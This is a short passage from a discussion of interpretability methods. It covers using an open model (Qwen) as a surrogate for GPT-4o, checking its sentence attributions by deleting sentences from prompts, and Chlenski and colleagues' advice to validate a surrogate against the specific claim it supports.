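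To check Qwen's choice of sentence, the researchers had to delete sentences from GPT-4o's own prompts, which already shows which sentence mattered. The surrogate can save money once a sample has shown when to trust it, but it isn't strictly necessary. It would be most useful for claims about GPT-4o's hidden states, but nobody outside OpenAI can check those claims. Chlenski and colleagues therefore recommend testing a surrogate at the level of the claim it has to support. Deleting sentences is a suitable test for claims about which evidence a model used, but may not be for claims about its circuits.
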